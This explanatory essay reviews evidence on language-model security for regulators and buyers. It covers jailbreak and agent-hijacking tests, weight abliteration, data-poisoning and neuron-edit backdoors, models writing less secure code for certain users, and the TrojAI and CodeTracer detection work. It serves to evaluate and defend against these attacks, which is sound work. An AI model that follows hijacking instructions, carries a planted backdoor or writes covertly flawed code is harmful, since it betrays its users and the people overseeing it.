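GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI attributes this to the model's safeguards responding to openly malicious framing, which these tasks lacked. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar result for Moonshot AI's newer model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. A model that recognises malicious phrasing and little else would therefore easily meet a legal duty to refuse malicious requests.

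Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easy it is to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Forum talk is weak evidence, but it is compatible with CAISI's figures, even though it seems to contradict them. Much hacking work apparently needs no jailbreak on this model, and anyone who hosts it can remove its refusals altogether.

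### The 2025 results for DeepSeek

Three DeepSeek models had done much worse when CAISI evaluated them in September 2025. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

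The jailbreak figures show the size of the problem better than the hijacking figure, which is only a ratio. "12 times as likely" could mean 6 per cent against 0.5 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent, and a bank would treat those cases very differently.

Chinese open-weight models had probably improved by 2026, since GLM-5.2 also did better than its Chinese contemporaries on the same tests. But the two years' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and the comparison models had changed. Outsiders also can't rerun HijackEval, which CAISI keeps private, perhaps to stop developers training on it. They have to trust an agency whose 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The favourable findings on GLM-5.2 are some evidence that politics alone doesn't determine the agency's results.

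### What a score of zero rules out

The bank can infer from the result of zero against public attacks that a fraudster who copies a known attack from the internet will probably fail. This is somewhat useful, because many fraudsters do that. But such results are weak evidence about fraudsters who adapt their attacks, as CAISI had already concluded from earlier hijacking experiments.

A public competition provides better evidence of what determined people can do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common.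 A regulator with a small budget could therefore screen weak models using attacks developed against strong ones, but a list of attacks that had worked on weak models would be a poor test of a strong one.

Because Z.ai published the weights, the fraudster can also run his own copy of GLM-5.2 and test attacks on it for as long as he likes without the bank noticing. CAISI's adaptive search had only a limited number of tries.

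The published weights matter more directly for jailbreaks, because a user can edit them so that the model stops refusing, a procedure known as abliteration, or fine-tune the model to the same end. CAISI did not test any models altered in these ways, and it describes its prompt-based results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. If 5 per cent of malicious requests succeed through prompting, the success rate for someone with the weights and modest skill may be close to 100 per cent. A jailbreak test of an open-weight model is therefore mostly relevant to people who can only prompt a copy that someone else hosts, such as the bank's customers.

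### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's counterpart to CAISI and has tested more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of malicious requests, and it has found at least one in every system it tested. The time taken to develop the attack is therefore a more informative measure of a system's resistance than whether an attack succeeded.

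UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's defences in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's defences required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as separate models that monitor conversations. Across models, general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

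Progress is uneven, even within one model. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models can't fix a jailbreak after release because the weights are on other people's computers, and whoever hosts the model can disable any separate monitor.

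In spring 2026 the red team spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final safeguards worked. A legal duty to fix what testers find would need to include a retest to check the developer's fix.

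Developers have since invested heavily in finding these attacks first. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes, citing OpenAI's own documentation, that UK AISI still found several vulnerabilities in the model. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but without a figure for the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak, outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is.

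Hours of effort are a promising unit for a legal standard. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no such figure, but a regulator could require that testers of a stated skill level find no universal jailbreak within, say, 100 hours. The skill level matters because a novice would need far longer than UK AISI's experts, who may be slower than the best attackers. New tools also shorten the time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that took 7 hours to break in 2025 may take less now, so a certificate based on effort needs a date and an expiry.

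Seven hours is also a low barrier in absolute terms. A criminal group could justify hiring an expert for a day if the attack then works on every request, and the developer's best protection may be to notice the attack early and block it.

### Certified robustness, and why it stops at images

The tests so far record what particular attackers achieved. Certified robustness is a stronger guarantee, a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer to an input, even a change nobody has tried. The best-known method for certifying large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard bound in 2019.

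Take a photograph of a stop sign. The method makes many copies, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classifies each noisy copy. The most common label becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to the photograph smaller than R can alter the answer, where

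R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value, also called the Euclidean distance.

In the worst case, a change of size r could lower the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raise the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The answer cannot flip until the two are equal, so setting them equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

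With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and multiplying by 0.25 gives R ≈ 0.64. At that distance both worst-case probabilities reach 50 per cent.

This is a small radius. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A sticker on the stop sign would change the image far more than the guarantee covers. Adding more noise enlarges the radius but makes the classifier less accurate, because the noise degrades the images. Testers also have to estimate pA by sampling, so even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the radius at 99.9 per cent confidence would be only about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. The proof shows only that the label stays the same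 within the radius, so it can certify a wrong answer.

The guarantee does not apply to the bank's assistant. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, which makes it possible to count votes. An assistant writes open-ended text, where replies with the same meaning may share no words and a single "not" can reverse what a reply means. There is also no obvious way to add a little random noise to a sentence. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by deleting or replacing words at random, and can certify some text classifiers against changes to a limited number of words. But the fraudster who hides instructions in an email can write as many words as he wants, and there is no original email to measure his changes against.

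A law could reasonably require a certified radius for, for example, a camera that reads road signs, if small pixel changes are a real threat to it. For language models, the available evidence is a record of failed attacks and how much effort went into them.

### No backdoor test in the report

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked CAISI with evaluating frontier models from China. CAISI says it must assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, among other things, and the plan specifically mentions possible backdoors.

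The GLM-5.2 report contains no backdoor test. CAISI had the weights on its own servers, but its published tests of safeguards and security all work by giving the model inputs and observing what it does. Like an accuracy score, these tests would miss a backdoor that only a rare input triggers. CAISI's published findings on other Chinese models also include no backdoor test. Its 2025 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered cyber abilities.

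CAISI gives no reason for the omission. It may have no tool it trusts for a model of this size (a later section examines Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models), or it may keep such work classified. Either reason would be understandable, but a bank's compliance officer could easily read a government security assessment as confirmation that the model is secure. A statutory test report should have to list the tests the agency did not run.

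CAISI published its findings a month after Z.ai released the weights, when they could no longer be recalled even if the results were bad. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model for roughly two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risk. If developers did this routinely, testers could examine a model before its weights were released, though two weeks would be tight at CAISI's current pace.

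### Voluntary access and Executive Order 14409

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers to test closed American models. Transformer points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI's funding in 2026 was about $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff.

British access is also voluntary and depends partly on the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1. In October, a British minister announced that the institute was testing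 the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement, although Mondaq suggests that the damage to a developer's reputation from staying out may make participation close to compulsory. Several agencies, including NIST, must build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold.

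The order concerns what a model can do to other people's systems. The benchmark it describes doesn't cover whether attackers can hijack the model or whether somebody has planted a backdoor in it. The secrecy makes sense for hacking abilities, since a public threshold could help adversaries, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers for money, act as independent assessors. A bank would benefit little from either arrangement unless someone published at least the method and the result.

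Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2026, cites people familiar with the matter who said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The White House had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. But the GLM-5.2 report appeared on 17 July and the Kimi K3 report on 23 July, so the halt was either short or incomplete. Both reports concern Chinese models, and if that pattern holds, American buyers will know more about the weaknesses of foreign models than of the domestic models most of them use.

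### The Booz Allen tests of Chinese coding models

In May 2026 the private contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested for something closer to a backdoor. It asked four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write code, and varied how it described the user. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the security flaws in code written for a neutral user with those in code written for a US government agency.

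| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

Booz Allen concludes that the government should block Chinese models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the firm has an interest in the matter because it sells AI evaluation services and government technology work. The article also points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one. This result complicates the case for a ban based on country of origin.

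The small sample and the refusals are both reasons for some caution about the numbers. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. The test covered five models, eight tasks, 27 descriptions of the user and two languages, or 2,160 combinations. That leaves fewer than one scored run per combination on average, although the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. A change of 5 per cent could easily be chance. Refusals could also bias the comparison if a model refuses different kinds of task for different users, because the scored samples would then differ in more than the user. The result for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a single experiment that someone without a product to sell should repeat.

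The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. The firm gave the models matching tasks aimed at China and at Russia, and says that every Chinese vendor's model refused the China version "in all cases". But its own chart shows mean refusal rates for China-related tasks ranging from 8 per cent for DeepSeek to 80 per cent for MiniMax, so the models can't have refused every time, though they may well treat Chinese subjects differently.

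Booz Allen says that it found no backdoors in the code and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Fox News reports comparisons with "sleeper agents" (models with a backdoor) and mixed views among the experts it interviewed. A planted trigger could make the output change when the prompt mentions the US government, but so could ordinary training.

An earlier case suggests that insecure code can be a side effect of training rather than sabotage. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure payment software for a neutral user. When the prompt placed the user at a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely, and produced a program that was not valid PHP. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party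 Line*, summarises the wider finding that subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party made the model's code less secure. A saboteur would want code that runs and contains one well-hidden hole. The broken code suggests instead that training the model to avoid these subjects also damaged its work on harmless tasks that mention them.

Booz Allen's records contain a similar example. On an air-defence task, MiniMax's written reasoning cited a rule against military assistance, but the model then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. This looks like a half-suppressed refusal. Such a refusal explains the Qwen3-Coder result less well, because ordinary US government software is not an obvious political taboo. A planted behaviour remains possible in that case.

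To narrow this down, researchers could replace "US" with the names of other governments and see whether the flaws fade gradually as the wording becomes less sensitive or disappear abruptly. They could also check whether the flaws vary randomly or are the same exploitable one each time. A gradual change and varied flaws would suggest a side effect. But a careful attacker could choose a broad trigger and vary the flaws, so the model's behaviour alone may never show whether they were intended. Records of the training data might settle it, if the developer kept them and agreed to share them.

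The exploitable flaw is equally dangerous to a bank that uses one of these models to write its software, whichever explanation is right. A legal duty to test whether the code's security changes with the user's stated identity would cover both explanations, whereas a duty to search for deliberate backdoors would miss the side effect. Testers would have to run each prompt many times. If a flaw appears in one response out of ten, a tester who runs the prompt once will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and one who runs it 15 times will miss it about 21 per cent of the time. Booz Allen says that most companies' procurement checks run each prompt only once by default.

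## The 250-document poisoning experiment: what checks on training data can catch

A developer that has kept its training data can search it for whatever taught a model to write insecure code, but the search is harder if the attacker needed only a few documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained. The team came mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

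### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight (a token is a word or part of a word), a common rule for using a computing budget well. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

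The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

They measured it with perplexity, which describes how hard a text is to predict. If a language model gives the *i*-th token of a text the probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then the perplexity of a text of *n* tokens is

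exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and the researchers counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

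The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet it learned the backdoor just as well and at a similar stage of training. One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't expect a large dataset to protect it. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data.

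### Larger models and more harmful behaviour

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights, and the leading models are much larger. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed over a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is a good reason to expect, though not proof, that it stays small in larger models.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple to learn, so a backdoor that makes an agent do something harmful in a particular situation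 might need more documents.

A follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, October 2026), supplies part of the missing evidence. Zhang pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, and it behaved normally on clean inputs. A dangerous backdoor can therefore survive clean post-training, at least in models this small. Among the three sizes tested, the attack worked better on larger models.

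But 0.1 per cent of a corpus of 100 million similar documents would be 100,000 documents, far more than 250. Attacks still succeeded, though possibly rarely, when only 0.0005 per cent of the data was poisoned, which would be 500 documents in the same corpus. Zhang varied the share of poisoned data, so the experiment does not show that a fixed 250 documents could make a large agent run an attacker's commands.

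### What China's standard tells developers to sample

If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, lawmakers may want developers to inspect their data. China already has detailed rules on inspection, which its national cybersecurity standards committee published in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

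Under the standard, a provider must check a random sample from each data source before collecting from it, and another sample afterwards. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also filter all its training data. The standard's assessment method then involves two further checks for each type of data, such as text or images:

- People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 per cent must pass.
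- Software examines at least 10 per cent of the data, using keywords or classifiers, and at least 98 per cent must pass.

The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content, including incitement to subvert state power, pornography, ethnic discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and defamation. Planted triggers are not on the list, so a document that teaches a model to write gibberish after an odd phrase would pass, as would working code with a security hole.

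The drafters wanted to limit the proportion of objectionable material, and a sample of 4,000 items is more than enough for that. If 5 per cent of a corpus is objectionable, the sample will contain about 200 examples, give or take 14. The sampling rules were not written to find backdoors, and a legislature that copied them to deal with poisoning would be making a mistake.

A separate clause of the Chinese standard requires providers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. An assessor verifies this by reading the provider's technical plans and training records. The clause does not specify a method or a detection rate.

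### The odds of drawing a poisoned document

Imagine a corpus of 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Each random draw has a 1 in 400,000 chance of picking a poisoned one. For a sample of 4,000, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 1 per cent.

Inspectors must then recognise the poisoned document. If they do so half the time, the chance of discovery falls to about 0.5 per cent. They would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one that is poisoned. At a minute each, that would take one person 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

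Software can read far more documents than people can: a 10 per cent check covers 10 million and would include, on average, 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, so the difficulty is almost entirely in recognising them. Even if the software recognised all 25, the data would still pass, because a pass mark of 98 per cent allows 200,000 of the 10 million documents to fail. The manual check similarly allows 160 of its 4,000 items to fail. A rule against poisoning would need a different criterion, under which a single confirmed case obliges the developer to investigate its source.

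Sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of the bank's 20,000 past customer conversations contained poison, a sample of 4,000 would include about 50 of them, and an attentive reader might notice a strange phrase recurring. The dataset would still pass the Chinese check, because 50 in 4,000 is only 1.25 per cent.

The Chinese standard is stricter about examples that people label to make a model safer. At least one person other than the labeller must approve each example. This is a better model for a rule on poisoning, especially because Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Reviewing every item is feasible for thousands of examples but not for a pretraining corpus.

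### Source records and filters

Provenance records list the source of each piece of training data and the date the developer obtained it. They are most useful when the developer also stores a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string computed from the contents that changes if even one letter does. Before training, the developer can recompute the hashes and compare them with the stored ones to detect files that were altered after collection. If the developer later learns that a document is poisoned, it can look up the source and remove everything else that came from it.

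The Chinese standard requires such records, but not hashes. Providers need collection records for data they gather themselves. For data they buy, they need a contract and the seller's assurances about source, quality and safety. An assessor checks at least 1,000 self-collected items for details such as timestamps and sources.

A record can't show whether a document was already poisoned when the developer collected it. A web page that an attacker poisoned last year still gets an accurate record and a valid hash. Documents from reputable sources can be poisoned too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens.

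Filtering examines the content itself. Software scores each document, for instance on how improbable its text is or how closely it resembles known attacks. The developer sets a cut-off and discards the documents that fail it, preferably after people have read some of them to see what the filter would remove.

False alarms matter much less here than in a scan of a finished model, because the developer can discard a suspicious document without proving anything about it. Suppose a mediocre filter catches 60 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly discards 1 per cent of clean ones. In the corpus of 100 million documents, it would remove 150 of the 250 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. The developer would hardly miss the clean ones, and 100 poisoned documents would remain, which was too few for the attack to succeed in the 2025 experiment. An attacker could respond by planting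 1,000 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 90 per cent of them to leave only 100.

The defender also has the advantage of moving second, since the attacker must choose the poisoned examples first and the developer can then adapt how it inspects the data and the trained model. Souly and colleagues make this point to defend publishing their work.

Filters can easily spot gibberish, but they do worse when the poison looks ordinary, and insecure code can resemble the code around it. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested several existing defences against poisoned programming examples. A standard code analyser missed disguised flaws, asking a language model to find the poison was ineffective, and grouping similar files did not separate the poisoned from the clean. Souly and colleagues also mention research in which a model learned a planted response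 that never appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for that response would find nothing.

### Tracing a bad output with CodeTracer

Because some poisoned data will get past any filter, Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer, a three-stage method for use after an attack has worked. It starts from a report that a code-writing model has produced dangerous output, then searches the fine-tuning data for the files that caused it.

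A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the user's prompt and the bad code and writes a "fingerprint" of the flaw. The fingerprint describes what the code does and why that is unsafe, and lists other ways of writing the same thing. It leaves out superficial details such as variable names.

CodeTracer then narrows the search. It splits each training file *d* into functions d₁, d₂ and so on, and a separate model *f* converts each function into a list of numbers that represents its content. The same model converts the bad code *c*. The score of the file is

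H(c, d) = maxᵢ sim(f(c), f(dᵢ)),

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two such lists match. Taking the maximum matters because a few bad lines in a long file would barely affect an average. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

Finally, the language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and outputs yes or no for whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

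In the main tests, Gao and colleagues mixed 20 poisoned files (140 for one type of attack) with 80,000 clean Python files. They tried eight attacks and three security flaws, including turning off the check that a website is genuine. CodeTracer missed no more than 3 per cent of the poisoned files in any combination of attack and flaw, while ten other tracing methods missed 17 to 100 per cent. When the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. The method also worked with 8 million clean files and against two attacks designed to evade it.

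The false positives are harder to judge. In one test CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, which the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. The low rate is also partly a result of the design. Only 500 files reach the last stage for each reported output, so even a language model that flagged all of them would have a false-positive rate of only about 0.6 per cent. A regulator should ask for the share of flagged files that are really poisoned, which is more informative.

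Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the false-positive rate is meaningful only if the clean test files include enough code that resembles the poisoned code. It also notes that the same language model writes the fingerprint and judges the candidates.

How much the false positives matter depends on how the developer uses the result. CodeTracer looks for files with the same unsafe behaviour and cannot distinguish planted files from accidental ones. A programmer who switched off a security check to save time will have written much the same code as a saboteur. Removing both files is sensible if the developer only wants to retrain the model, since both teach the flaw. But a developer that wants to accuse a contributor or sue a data supplier will need more evidence, because two thirds of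 the files on the list were not planted.

Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad outputs honestly. They acknowledge that someone could fabricate a report to mislead the investigation, and suggest that a person review reports first. They also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning. If the bank's assistant got its backdoor earlier, from the supplier's data, a search of the bank's own files can't find the cause, but it will still retrieve the 500 files that look most similar and may flag some of them.

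### A buyer who never sees the data

The Microsoft report *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints in this supply chain can make coding agents run malicious code. A company that downloads a dataset to fine-tune its own agent can at least sample and filter it. This isn't possible with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights and doesn't include the training documents. The company therefore has nothing to search with CodeTracer either, and the supplier holds any provenance records.

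Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes another Microsoft demonstration from the same week, in which researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small computing units of a model. No check on training data would reveal such an edit, because it doesn't involve poisoned data. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run an attacker's code. The attacker needs access to the stored weights, which a compromised account might provide. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

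Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the original model it supposedly derives from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while the planted edits make large changes to a small number of them. The bank could make this comparison if the publisher provided an authentic original. But if the original learned a backdoor from poisoned data, both models contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

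Article 15 of the EU rules calls for the bank to take appropriate measures against poisoning, but only its supplier can inspect most of the data. A more useful rule could require the supplier to keep its training data and source records for as long as customers use the model, and to search them when a customer submits a credible report of a planted behaviour. The supplier would not need to show the customer the data, which would avoid some disputes over copyright and privacy. But the supplier has an incentive to find nothing, so an independent auditor should be able to repeat the search. Searching a whole pretraining corpus would also cost more than CodeTracer's 33 cents.

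Meanwhile, the bank can limit the damage a backdoor could do. Microsoft advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run agent-written code in an isolated environment, and require human approval for risky actions. The bank still has to examine the finished model to find out whether it has a backdoor.

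## The TrojAI programme: competitions to detect planted backdoors

Government agencies often buy AI models from outside suppliers and, like the bank, receive the weights without the training data. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to build tools for this situation. The tools were meant to detect backdoors, which the programme calls trojans, quickly and reliably before anyone deployed a model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes tools that did very well on many small models but little better than guessing on the last set of language models.

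### How the competitions worked

The programme ran as a series of competitions called rounds. For each round, testers led by NIST trained a set of models for one kind of task and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models with labels showing which were compromised, and research teams used these to build detectors. NIST then ran each detector on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard that anyone could enter.

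NIST withheld the test models from the teams because the aim was an automatic tool, and people with access to the models could have worked on each one by hand. It also kept a separate holdout set to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test models through repeated submissions.

The testers built 19,264 models for the rounds, including image classifiers, object detectors, text models, malware detectors, language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The largest had 9 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. The first rounds each came with about a thousand example models labelled clean or compromised. Some later rounds came with only two, one clean and one compromised, because a real buyer would rarely have many examples to learn from.

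The backdoors varied widely. A coloured polygon on a traffic sign made a classifier misread the sign, sometimes only if the polygon had a particular colour or position. A patch on one zebra made an object detector miss that zebra while still finding the others. A simulated vehicle drove at an obstacle when bystanders moved in a flanking pattern. Some language models answered a question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product.

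The rounds left out another 28,235 models. Some were surplus, and others, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, missed the standards for accuracy or for how often the trigger worked. The rounds therefore mostly measured how well detectors find backdoors that work reliably.

### Two ways of scoring a detector

Each detector estimated the probability *p* that a model contained a backdoor. The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of a penalty for each model: −ln(*p*) if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.69, and the early target was half of that.

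Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Assigning a clean model a 0.999 probability of being compromised incurs a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and some spent more effort on this than on detection. In one round, a team restricted its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the lowest penalty. Another of the team's submissions distinguished clean models from compromised ones better but received a higher penalty.

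The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is a fairer way to compare detectors, but a regulator cannot tell from it how many backdoors a scan will catch, because that depends on the score at which the detector flags a model.

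If the scores of clean and backdoored models both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the alarm is set so that 5 per cent of clean models trigger it, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a detection rate of about 95 per cent, but an AUC of 0.90 to only about 57 per cent. A scanner could therefore meet a legal requirement of "an AUC of at least 0.9" and still miss more than four in ten backdoored models at that setting.

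### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a suspect model's weights, usually without running the model. A detector reduces the weights to statistics, such as the largest value in each layer, the average and the spread. A much simpler model, trained on labelled examples to recognise which combinations of statistics go with a backdoor, then scores the suspect model.

A team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) used a version simple enough to do by hand. In a classifier for five road signs, the last layer has one row of weights for each sign, and the classifier picks the sign whose row responds most strongly to the image. If a trigger is meant to make it label every image "speed limit", the speed-limit row must also respond to the features of all the other signs, so it accumulates large positive weights.

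Say the five rows add up to 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.1. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (3.1 − 1.2) / (3.1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.86.

With five values, a Q above about 0.71 indicates an outlier at 95 per cent confidence. The detector flags the model and identifies "speed limit" as the likely target. The test is designed for triggers that work on every image, so it may well miss one that affects only stop signs.

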